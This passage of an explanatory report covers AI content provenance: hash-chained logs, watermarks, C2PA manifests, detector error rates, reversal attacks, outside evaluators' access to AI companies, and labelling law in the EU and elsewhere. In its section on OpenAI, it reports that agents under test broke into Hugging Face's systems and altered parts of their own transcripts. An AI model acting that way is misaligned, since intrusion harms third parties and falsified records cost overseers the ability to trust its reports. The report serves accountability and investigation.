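However, a manager who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from record 2 onwards, producing a new chain with no internal errors. To make this detectable, the press office has to send the latest hash to someone outside, such as an auditor or a time-stamping authority. If it sent c852 to an auditor at 03:00, a rebuilt chain that gives 60fa for record 3 will not match the auditor's copy. The auditor does not need to see the records in advance.

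Lodging a hash protects only the entries already in the chain, and only from later edits. An edit at 02:30, before the office sent the hash, would go unnoticed, so a busy system should lodge hashes often. The chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the assistant sent another batch of messages through a mail account outside the logging system, all three hashes would still be correct. An investigator could find the omission only by comparing the log with someone else's records, such as the mail provider's list of deliveries or the alerts in residents' inboxes.

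Hash chains also complicate deletion. If the press office erases a record at a resident's request, an auditor can no longer recompute that link. One solution is to hash each record together with a random number and build the chain from those hashes. The office can then erase the record and the random number but keep the hash. If the hash were made from the record alone, someone could test likely records, such as every address in the street, until one produced the stored hash.

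### An interested keeper

The organisation that keeps a log is often the one its contents would harm. The company behind an image generator may not want to be linked to a picture that caused a panic, and the press office may prefer an incomplete record of who approved an alert. They can withhold this information without falsifying anything, by choosing a short retention period, leaving out the approval field, or searching for the wrong copy and reporting that they found nothing.

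A company's admission that its generator made the flood picture is therefore stronger evidence than a denial. The company has little reason to lie against its own interest, although its matching software may be wrong. If it reports no match, the newspaper needs to know how long the company keeps records, what it searched, and whether its software can recognise a crop of that size. A denial also doesn't cover images made with copies of a model that people have downloaded and run themselves.

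Outside access to the complete log would answer many of these doubts, but it would expose the people whose requests are in it.

### The dispute over ChatGPT conversations

A copyright case has tested this conflict. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's stored conversations because they might show the chatbot reproducing its articles or helping people avoid paying for them. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers who had agreed with OpenAI that it would store nothing.

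OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. By then the parties were arguing about a sample of 20 million older ones. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, because almost all of the sample had nothing to do with the newspapers. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details, and in January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision.

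Both sides had a reasonable argument. Publishers who receive only the results of OpenAI's own search must trust their opponent to choose the right terms and report everything it finds. But most of the people in the sample had no part in the dispute. Removing names and email addresses also does not always make a conversation anonymous, since someone who mentions a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job may be identifiable from the combination.

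The case also shows that a court can order a provider to keep conversations it promised to delete. The most dependable protection is not to collect the data, but then there is no log to consult when something goes wrong. A sensible compromise is to keep logs of ordinary chats for a short time and logs of actions that affect other people, such as payments or public alerts, for longer.

Storing codes in place of content can still expose that content. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite research in which attackers reconstructed recognisable images from three widely used kinds of fingerprint. A public search of past text could leak information too. An employer could submit an anonymous complaint and learn that a chatbot had helped to write it, which might narrow the list of suspects. Limiting the number of searches and requiring a reason for each would reduce this risk but make the service less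 useful to newsrooms.

### What outside investigators found at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had detailed records of the agents' actions, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was unaware of the attack. A log helps stop an incident only if a person or a monitoring program reads it in time.

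OpenAI later let outsiders examine some of these records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the access in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They could examine more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and written reasoning from one run of an agent.

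This material was enough to reconstruct the main sequence of events and estimate how many agents took part, but it was far too much for three people to read. They gave much of the analysis to AI tools, which METR describes as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Readers of the online forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected that METR had mostly used a model that was involved in the incident to a small extent. They quoted METR's example of an AI summary that was "substantially misleading" because it played down what an agent had done.

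The records also had gaps. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, but after METR questioned how OpenAI had compiled the datasets and whether they were complete, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied more data. Even the final collection lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. METR also found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, because the agents had been able to interfere with parts of their own record. All the false entries it saw were minor, but they are a good reason to record an agent's actions where the agent cannot reach them.

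Other questions remained open because OpenAI had excluded them. The investigation covered seven questions and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. In a shorter account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) writes that the scope excluded, among other matters, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

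The investigators also could not run the main model involved. According to a passage of METR's report quoted by LessWrong readers, OpenAI had withdrawn the model after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. A transcript shows what an agent did on one occasion. Without the model, the investigators could not change one condition at a time to see what had caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

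Some LessWrong readers argued that the report should not count as independent, since OpenAI set its scope and could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the arrangement. METR took no payment apart from the free model access. It says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some editing decisions. The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, so the company probably did not dictate them. The objection is stronger when applied to the questions that nobody was allowed to investigate.

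### Terms of access for evaluators

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both announced longer arrangements that place outside evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. Evaluators can see such information and report their conclusions. Anthropic requires that they hold no shares in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially.

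Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

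OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each working within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month, six-person project to find out whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

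| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Limited to an agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them | Assessors publish their findings, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information |
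| Right to explain the limits | METR may describe redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the company's pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot does not meet the pledge, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

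Control over publication may matter as much as access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect trade secrets. Their concern is legitimate, since a detailed account of how a company trains its models could help its competitors, but the same facts may be the evidence for a conclusion about safety.

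METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of how well the hidden records support its conclusions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different view.

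## What follows when the layers agree, conflict or are missing?

A detected watermark or a valid signed record is usually strong evidence of AI involvement, but finding neither is only weak evidence that AI was not involved. Using several layers from the same company makes it more likely that at least one survives, but the layers do not confirm one another. A conflict between layers needs explaining, but it rarely shows on its own which signal is misleading.

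### A worked example

Suppose a social network checks 10,000 images for a watermark. AI systems made 2,000 of them, and half of those carry a mark the network's detector can read. The detector finds 90% of the marks and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked images.

| | AI-made | Genuine | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a mark | 901 | 8 | 909 | 99.1% |
| Detector reports nothing | 1,099 | 7,992 | 9,091 | 12.1% |
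| All images | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20% |

The detector finds 900 of the 1,000 marks. It also wrongly reports a mark on nine of the 9,000 unmarked images, one of which is AI-made. A reported mark therefore raises the probability that an image is AI-made from 20% to 99%, but the absence of a reported mark lowers it only to 12%, because the detector reports no mark on more than half of the AI-made images.

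Before the check, the odds that AI made an image are 2,000 to 8,000, or 1 to 4. The detector flags 45% of AI images and 0.1% of genuine ones, so a flag multiplies those odds by about 450, while a clean result multiplies them by only 0.55.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | AI share of flagged images | AI share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.1% | 12.1% |
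| AI made only 100 of the images | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| 90% of AI images carry a mark | 99.5% | 4.5% |
| The detector errs on 5.9% of unmarked images | 67.0% | 12.1% |
| People add 50 genuine images with forged marks | 94.0% | 12.1% |

The lowest rate that Kazempourradi and colleagues found for TrustMark's own detector was 5.9%. At that rate, a third of the flagged images would be genuine.

In the last row, the detector works as before and finds all 50 forged marks. A laboratory can measure how often a detector errs, but the number of forgeries depends on who wants to discredit which pictures. About 92 forgeries would lower the first figure to 90%.

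Finding no mark in an image is informative only when most AI images carry readable marks. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used signed provenance or something similar. The share of images with marks could be different, because a few popular generators may produce most of the images in circulation.

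Watermark coverage can also change from one day to the next. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, used OpenAI's public checker to test 200 images from an OpenAI generator, all posted on X in the week after the generator's launch in April 2026. The checker found a SynthID watermark in none of the 145 images posted before 25 April and in 36 of the 55 posted from that day on. OpenAI did not announce the watermark until 19 May. A clean result for a picture posted on 22 April would therefore have given almost no indication of whether OpenAI's generator had made it.

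The checker also detected no marks in 200 genuine photographs, but with a sample of this size, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.8%. At that rate, the 99% in the worked example would fall to about 86%.

### Why one company's signals count once

Suppose a newspaper finds that the flood picture has a manifest and a watermark from the same generator, and that the company's log contains a match. The error rates of the three checks can be multiplied only if their errors are independent. In that case, if each check errs once in 1,000 cases, all three will be wrong together once in a billion.

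The three signals are not independent, because they all date from the moment when the company's software handled the picture. If a resident had uploaded a genuine photograph to brighten it, the same software could have signed a manifest, added a watermark and logged the result. The newspaper would find three signals of AI involvement and might wrongly conclude that the street was never flooded. A fault in the company's software, or an intruder with access to it, could also make all three signals wrong in the same way.

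The layers get lost more independently, since a single upload or crop rarely removes all of them. Using several layers therefore makes the newspaper more likely to find something, but adds much less to its confidence in what it finds.

Real corroboration has to come from a separate source, such as another photographer's picture of the same street or a copy published before the supposed date of generation. Even separate sources can share weaknesses. Ali tested three forensic detectors, which look for unintended traces of AI, on 2,000 genuine photographs. One wrongly flagged 336 of them, another 110 and the third only one. If the errors were unrelated, the first two detectors should have both flagged about 18 of the same photographs. They both flagged 33, although different developers had built them.

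### How a watermark leads back to a lost manifest

A company can link a watermark to a manifest so that the record remains available after somebody strips it from the file. For the flood picture, this would work as follows:

1. The generator's software embeds an identifier in the pixels as the watermark's payload.
2. It hashes the marked picture, signs the manifest and stores a copy in an online database under the same identifier.
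3. A social network removes the manifest from the file when someone uploads it.
4. A newspaper's checking program reads the identifier from the pixels, fetches the stored manifest and verifies the signature.
5. The program hashes the file it has and compares the result with the hash in the stored manifest.

C2PA calls the exact hash a "hard binding" and the watermark a "soft binding". A fingerprint can also serve as a soft binding if the database stores one for each manifest. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that version 2.4 of the standard forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one. In September 2026, C2PA listed 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints as soft-binding methods. A newspaper that doesn't know where a picture came from might have to try many of them.

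The last step succeeds if the social network removed only the manifest. If the network also compressed the picture, or someone cropped it, the file's data changed and the hash no longer matches. The watermark may still lead the newspaper to the right manifest, but that manifest is an authentic record of the picture before those changes.

The same mismatch would appear if someone copied the flood picture's watermark onto a genuine photograph. The watermark's identifier would lead to the flood picture's manifest, and the photograph would fail the hash check, as a crop does. An employee could notice the substitution by comparing the photograph with a thumbnail in the manifest. A fingerprint comparison could also help, but Young and colleagues warn that a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

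### Sixty combinations and two routes to high confidence

In a study for Microsoft, Young and colleagues examined what a checker could conclude from different results for a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. The manifest can be missing, present with a matching hash, or present with a mismatched hash. The watermark and the fingerprint each have five possible results, including a failed connection to the database.

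The study lists 60 combinations. Only 20 of them give high confidence that the file is the one the signer signed and that nobody has changed the signer's statements. A checker can reach those 20 by two routes:

- The file contains a valid manifest from a trusted signer, and the hash in it matches the file. This accounts for 16 combinations, regardless of the results for the watermark and fingerprint.
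- The watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file. This accounts for the other four. In two of them the file has no manifest. In the other two it has one with the wrong hash, perhaps because someone replaced the original manifest.

Young and colleagues rate ten of the other 40 combinations as low confidence and 18 as lowest confidence. They conclude that the remaining 12 support no statement about provenance. In all ten low-confidence combinations, the watermark leads to a manifest whose hash does not match. The table applies their ratings to copies of the flood picture.

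| Copy of the flood picture | Manifest in the file | Watermark | Fingerprint | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | Hash matches | Leads to a matching manifest | Match | File validates | High |
| Manifest removed, nothing else changed | None | Leads to a matching manifest | Match | Exact copy | High |
| Slightly cropped | None | Leads to a manifest with a different hash | Match | Modified | Low |
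| Cropped until the watermark fails | None | Not found | Match | Modified | Lowest |
| Changed until nothing matches | None | Not found | No match | Indeterminate | None |

This is an analysis of possible outcomes, not a field test, so although a third of the combinations give high confidence, the share of images that do may differ. Young and colleagues expect most files to fall in the bottom row until more companies use C2PA.

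They also assume favourable conditions, in which an AI company generates and signs the media in a secure online service, uses all three methods, and keeps databases linking each watermark and fingerprint to a manifest. Under those conditions, Microsoft can also vouch for the accuracy of statements about its own generator's output. According to the study, the most capable attackers, such as state agencies, would probably be able to defeat all three methods.

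Microsoft's finding that high confidence always requires a C2PA hash deserves some scrutiny, because Microsoft co-founded C2PA. The technical reasoning is sound, but the result follows largely from how Young and colleagues define high confidence. Their definition requires an exact copy, which only an exact hash can establish. A well-tested watermark in a cropped copy is much better evidence that AI helped to make the picture than "low confidence" suggests.

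### When a valid manifest contradicts the watermark

Under Microsoft's first route, a checker can stop as soon as it finds a valid manifest that matches the file, so it can miss a watermark that conflicts with the manifest. Nemecek and colleagues produced AI images with a watermark in the pixels and a signed manifest that mentioned only ordinary editing. The signature check and the watermark check both succeeded, and neither program received the other's result.

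The signed record left out the picture's AI origin, and nobody had to forge a signature to do this. Nemecek and colleagues, who call the result an "authenticated fake", point out that the C2PA specification does not require signers to declare AI origin. Microsoft's list of 60 has no entry for a matching manifest together with a watermark that leads to a manifest with a different hash, although Young and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive.

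The proposed remedy is a program that reads both the watermark and the manifest, and flags an image if the watermark indicates AI and the manifest does not. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including those that the researchers had compressed, cropped by 10% or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

The perfect score came from a narrow test. All the test images came from the same 500 synthetic pictures, and the program was given the expected watermark payload. The test shows that software can reliably compare two signals that the researchers planted, but it doesn't measure how often genuine photographs on a social network would be flagged. Still, the comparison is simple, and a platform that already reads both signals has little reason to skip it.

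An alarm does not prove deception, because an editing program may have recorded only the last change, or a photographer may have used AI to remove a scratch. The table lists several conflicts a newspaper might find when checking a picture of the flooded street.

| Finding | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| The manifest lists only ordinary edits, but the picture has an AI watermark | The signer left out the AI origin; AI made a small edit to a real photograph; someone forged the mark; the detector erred |
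| A visible "AI" icon, but no marker or manifest | The generator does not mark its output; the marks got lost; someone pasted the icon onto a real photograph |
| The picture has a company's watermark, but the company finds no match in its log | The company deleted the record; its search could not recognise the crop; another company uses the same watermark; someone forged the mark |
| The log contains a match, but an archive has an earlier copy | A user uploaded an existing picture to the AI system; the two pictures only look alike |
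| A trusted camera signed the picture, but a forensic detector reports AI | The detector erred; someone photographed a screen; the camera's signing system failed |

The dates resolve the conflict in the fourth row, because an AI system cannot have created a picture on Tuesday if a trustworthy archive already had it on Monday. Resolving the other conflicts usually requires information that isn't in the file, such as the photographer's earlier and later shots from the same spot.

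### When no signal is left

If a picture has no manifest or watermark and the company finds no match in its log, a forensic detector may be the only technical check left. Young and colleagues recommend using one after the other methods have failed, as does Fritz. Detectors are also the main technical defence against images from open models whose users never applied a mark.

Detectors vary widely in accuracy. Young and colleagues tentatively suggest about 95% for detectors like Microsoft's own, on images that come from known generators and haven't been altered to avoid detection. They also cite research in which the precision of publicly available detectors fell below 70% on difficult images, so more than 30% of the images flagged as AI-generated were genuine.

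Ali found that a detector can do badly on images from a new generator. The test used 2,000 images from OpenAI's newly launched model and 2,000 genuine photographs.

| Detector | AI images found | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned single model | 85.0% | 16.8% |
| Combination of two models | 79.1% | 5.5% |
| Community Forensics | 7.5% | 0.05% |
| At least two of the three agree | 69.5% | 1.7% |

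Community Forensics had reported an accuracy of 89.2% for its detector. The detector gave the new AI images higher scores than the genuine photographs, but nearly all of the AI images scored below its threshold for reporting AI. Someone who saw only the detector's verdict would have believed that most of the AI images were real.

A detector of this quality cannot settle whether an image without a reported watermark is AI-generated. In the worked example, 9,091 images have no reported watermark, and 1,099 of them are AI images. The combination of two models would flag about 869 of these, along with 440 genuine photographs, so one flag in three would be wrong. If the network required two of the three detectors to agree, it would flag about 763 AI images and 132 genuine ones. The AI share of flagged images would rise from 66% to 85%, but the network would miss 336 AI images.

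In a smaller test with 400 images, Ali added a commercial detector and OpenAI's SynthID check. At least one of the five methods flagged 28% of the genuine photographs, but two or more flagged only 2%. Requiring at least two methods to agree still caught 91.5% of the AI images, compared with 98% when one was enough. Ali did not test whether one good detector with a stricter threshold would do as well. The genuine photographs dated from 2004 to 2014, before phones routinely processed pictures with AI, so the error rate could be higher for recent photographs.

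Young and colleagues describe a paradox in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so it does more harm when it labels a fake as genuine. A forensic result is therefore useful as a reason to investigate a picture, but too weak to outweigh a valid signature from a well-protected camera.

### Making real photographs look synthetic

Reversal attacks exploit the difference between what a signal establishes and what people take it to mean. Suppose a resident photographs the real flood, and someone who wants to deny it happened uses an AI tool to remove a piece of litter from the corner of the picture. The tool accurately records that AI edited the image and adds its watermark. The person then posts the edited copy with a screenshot from an AI checker. Every signal is correct, but many viewers will conclude that the flood was invented.

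Young and colleagues use a similar case to compare two displays. A checker that reads only the watermark reports that the picture is AI-generated or modified. A checker that fetches the manifest can display a thumbnail of the original and highlight the corner that changed, so viewers can see that the water was already in the original. That helps only if the editing software recorded these details and viewers look at them.

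A forger can also do the reverse, signing a synthetic picture with a stolen certificate so that it passes as a camera photograph until the theft becomes known. Changing the date in a photograph's unsigned metadata can mislead people in a similar way, without any AI. They may dismiss a picture of today's flood as an old one, or panic over a picture of an old flood because they think it is happening now.

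People have already used suspicion of AI to discredit authentic evidence. In EDMO's *The First AI War*, fact-checkers at the Iranian organisation Factnameh report that residents filled social media with authentic pictures during the Israeli strikes on Tehran in June 2025, and that people falsely called some of them fake. The fact-checkers had expected to find old pictures passed off as new. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that when the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, people dismissed documentation of war crimes as fabricated before anyone had examined it.

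Some people support such claims with what looks like technical evidence. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes an image that purports to be a heatmap analysis of a photograph taken in Iran. AI can also cast doubt on real people without anyone intending it. Tech Policy Press' *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* argues that AI-enhanced pictures made the true stories of women protesters easier to doubt. This case is closest to the litter example, because the women were real and sceptics could point to the AI changes.

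These accounts show that the motive exists and that false accusations spread, but they don't show anyone forging a watermark or replacing a manifest. Guilty people can benefit from such accusations without any technical skill, an advantage legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". However, as more platforms display watermark results, a forged mark or a trivial AI edit could make the same accusation more convincing.

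### Should platforms show weaker signals?

Young and colleagues disagree with Fritz about what a platform should tell the public when it finds a watermark but no valid manifest. Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools consider showing the public only high-confidence results. Forensic investigators could also see weaker signals, and any tool that showed those signals more widely would have to distinguish them clearly. Fritz, who wrote as an independent expert under contract to the European Commission, would let a platform label an image as AI-generated based on its watermark alone, if the platform is confident in the result.

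The cropped flood picture keeps its watermark but its hash doesn't match, so Microsoft's approach would give the public no label, while Fritz's would produce an accurate one. If a social network has compressed the real photograph with the litter removed and stripped its manifest, Microsoft's approach would again produce no label, but Fritz's could mark this substantially genuine photograph as AI-generated.

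Microsoft argues that people place too much trust in uncertain results. A watermark shows that a system that adds watermarks handled the content at some point, but not how much the system changed it. Google's researchers accept part of this argument. *SynthID-Image* (2025), their paper on Google's image watermark, concludes that watermarking does not solve the provenance problem by itself and needs C2PA and other tools. It also lists partly watermarked content as a problem for future work.

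A recent dispute in Britain supports Microsoft's caution. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Google opened its SynthID detector for images and videos to users worldwide on 7 October 2026. Two weeks later, the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published an investigation of five images shared by politicians, which Google's tool had described as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Five disputed images cannot establish an error rate, and a small AI edit that the poster had forgotten or never noticed could produce the same result as a false positive. But the public could not tell from the wording "made or edited" whether a photograph had been retouched or invented.

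Fritz argues that metadata disappears so often that a platform relying on it will miss much of the AI content it could identify. Fritz accepts that detection is probabilistic, but expects a good watermark to produce very few false positives when nobody is trying to deceive the detector.

Ali's test supports this argument. X had removed the manifests from all 200 AI images, so a checker that relied on manifests would have identified none of them. OpenAI's watermark check identified 36 and made no errors on the 200 genuine photographs. A platform like X could do better than an outside checker by reading each manifest before removing it, but only if the file still had its manifest when the user uploaded it.

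Four kinds of evidence would help to settle the disagreement:

- The error rate of each watermark detector on many thousands of genuine uploads, including recent phone photographs that AI software has sharpened or brightened.
- The number of forged marks and trivial AI edits on a platform, compared with the number of AI images that have lost their manifests.
- The share of AI images that still have a valid manifest when they reach the platform. If it is high, showing only high-confidence results costs little.
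- An experiment in which people see the same posts with no notice, a cautious notice or a plain AI label, and then judge both the picture's origin and whether the event happened.

A label can lower belief in a true claim, and a missing label can make a synthetic picture seem genuine. Fritz suggests cautious wording, such as "It may have been generated or altered by AI", for images that a platform has identified by detection. This is more accurate than "AI-generated" when an image has a watermark but no manifest, though people may not notice the difference.

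On present evidence, a cautious notice based on a well-tested watermark seems justified for most posts. Few people have a reason to forge a mark on a holiday picture, so nearly all the marks detected there should be real. Microsoft's restraint makes more sense for pictures of wars, elections or police violence. People have strong reasons to discredit such pictures, so forged marks and trivial edits are likely to account for a larger share of detections, and a wrong label could lead the public to dismiss the only photograph of a crime.

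## Which layers does the law require?

None of the five jurisdictions compared here requires all four layers. The EU, California, China, India and South Korea all regulate visible disclosure, and all but South Korea require a machine-readable signal in at least some output. Signed provenance is mostly voluntary. Laws that require internal logs usually do so for purposes other than recognising AI content.

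| | Visible disclosure | Marker | Signed provenance | Internal log | Main rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Chatbot notice; labels on deepfakes and some text | Machine-readable mark on images, audio, video and text | Only under the voluntary Code | Only for high-risk systems, for at least six months | 2 August 2026; high-risk logs from 2 December 2027 |
| California | Large providers must offer users a visible disclosure | Hidden disclosure in images, audio and video | Large platforms must preserve and show it from 2027; new cameras must offer a hidden record from 2028 | None in this law | 2 August 2026 |
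| China | Providers, platforms and users all have labelling duties | Metadata tag; watermark encouraged | Not required | Six months when a user receives output without a visible label | 1 September 2025 |
| India | Prominent label on realistic synthetic images, audio and video | Permanent metadata or a similar mechanism | One possible way to comply | None specific to AI output | 20 February 2026 |
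| South Korea | Advance notice; clear label on deepfakes | One permitted way to label other output | Not required | None specific to AI output | 22 January 2026 |

Older summaries of these laws can be out of date. California delayed the start of its AI Transparency Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026, and India dropped a draft rule that a label must cover 10% of the picture.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

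Article 50 divides the work between providers, who build AI systems, and deployers such as the press office. Four of its duties concern AI content and conversation:

- **Chatbot notice.** Providers must design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- **Machine-readable marking.** Providers must make synthetic images, audio, video and text detectable as AI-made or AI-altered.
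- **Deepfake labels.** Deployers must disclose that an image, recording or video is a deepfake.
- **Text labels.** Deployers must disclose AI-made text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

People must receive the visible notices no later than their first interaction or exposure. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

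The press office's picture is probably a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic picture of a known street under water fits that definition, while a cartoon of the same street probably would not. A realistic picture of an invented street would also fit. Reed Smith, another law firm, reports that under the European Commission's guidelines, "existing" includes things that could plausibly exist.

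These duties largely do not apply to the cropped copy. The person who posted it did not use an AI system to make or alter the picture, and the social network is not a deployer if it only distributes what others have made. Article 50 therefore requires a label on the city's website but not on the copy that deceives people, although other EU law may require a very large platform to act against such posts.

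The written flood warning does not need a label if someone reviews it and the city takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Signatories to the Code that rely on this exception must name whoever is responsible and describe how they organise the review. They do not have to document each review, so a resident who doubts that anyone read a particular warning would have to ask whether the press office kept an approval log.

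### What the July guidelines changed

The European Commission published its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explained that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once translators had finished all the language versions. By 5 November, the web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act, but they cannot change it, and the EU's courts make the final decision on what it means.

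Under the changes to the guidelines, providers need not mark translations, source code, short outputs, messages between machines or intermediate material in a closed production process, according to Reed Smith. Companies can also leave purely internal business output unmarked, but only if they run the system in a controlled environment, guard against foreseeable misuse and do not intend to share the output outside the organisation.

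The guidelines are stricter about advertising. An advertiser can show a real product against an AI-generated background without a label, but an AI image that makes the product look better than it is counts as a deepfake. Article 50 allows a less intrusive disclosure for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. According to Reed Smith, the guidelines don't extend this to purely informative or commercial content, and they treat a work that is both informative and creative as informative. The press office's flood illustration probably wouldn't qualify.

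AI agents must disclose that they are artificial and whom they represent. If residents could reply to the flood alert and the assistant answered them, it would have to identify itself as an AI acting for the city.

For images, audio and video, the labelling duty depends on the date of generation, so a deepfake made in July 2026 needs no label even if someone publishes it now. For text, it depends on the date of publication, so the duty covers a draft from July that a city publishes in September.

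### Two layers under the voluntary Code

Article 50 requires a machine-readable mark but does not prescribe a technique. The Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 fills this gap for companies that choose to sign it. Its first section covers providers' marks and detectors, and its second covers deployers' labels, including the optional EU icons that the Commission tested on users.

The European Commission's Code calls for providers to apply two layers to most content. The first is digitally signed metadata that records whether AI generated or altered the content, with a time-stamp if the time is available to the system. The second is an imperceptible watermark. The Code doesn't prescribe a specific signing standard, though the law firm Cooley expected companies to use C2PA or an equivalent (*EU AI Act*, 2026).

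| Output | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Images, audio, video, and text in a file such as a PDF | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Free-form text, such as a chat reply, of about 200 tokens or more | A watermark |
| Shorter free-form text | No mark |
| Output that cannot leave a closed, mainly instructive environment in a physical product | One layer |
| Any output for which the provider can prove that one technique is good enough | One layer |

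Free-form text needs only one layer because it cannot carry metadata. The Code expects the 200-token limit to fall as methods improve. The last row may matter more in future. Under it, a provider can drop a layer if the remaining technique is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable enough to match the usual combination, and if the provider can convince the authorities of this with recognised tests.

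The rule on signatures also has a gap. Signatories must protect their signing keys except where the setting does not allow it, for example when a model runs on the user's own computer. The exception is sensible, but a signature made in such a setting is much weaker evidence than one made in a data centre.

### Who can check for the marks

Signatories must provide a detector, normally free to use, for every marking technique they apply. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if their detector is expensive to run, but they may not charge regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools or civil society organisations.

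A provider must give the general public access to the detector if the public may see the content. The main exception is text watermarks, whose results can mislead, so a provider may limit access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including journalists. The Code therefore permits a restricted service like Anthropic's, but a newsroom that qualifies should be able to get access, and the restriction is supposed to end when better methods are available.

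The result must indicate whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or forensic detection, as far as technically possible. On request, the user also receives a signed copy of the result with a hash of the file and the time of the check. A newspaper could keep this copy to prove later what the detector's result was for the flood picture. The provider must delete the picture as soon as the check is over.

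By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to find the right detector for a picture of unknown origin, in at least one of these ways:

- They can support a common access method that routes a query to the right detector.
- They can add a "signpost", a publicly readable signal in the content that indicates which detector to use.
- They can run a shared detector that any other signatory may join.
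- They can adopt another solution that works comparably well.

A signpost would save the most effort, but anyone who can read it may be able to copy it onto other content. The newspaper should therefore use it only to find a detector, and treat the detector's result as the evidence. The common access method avoids this weakness but depends on many companies keeping their services online.

### How logging became optional

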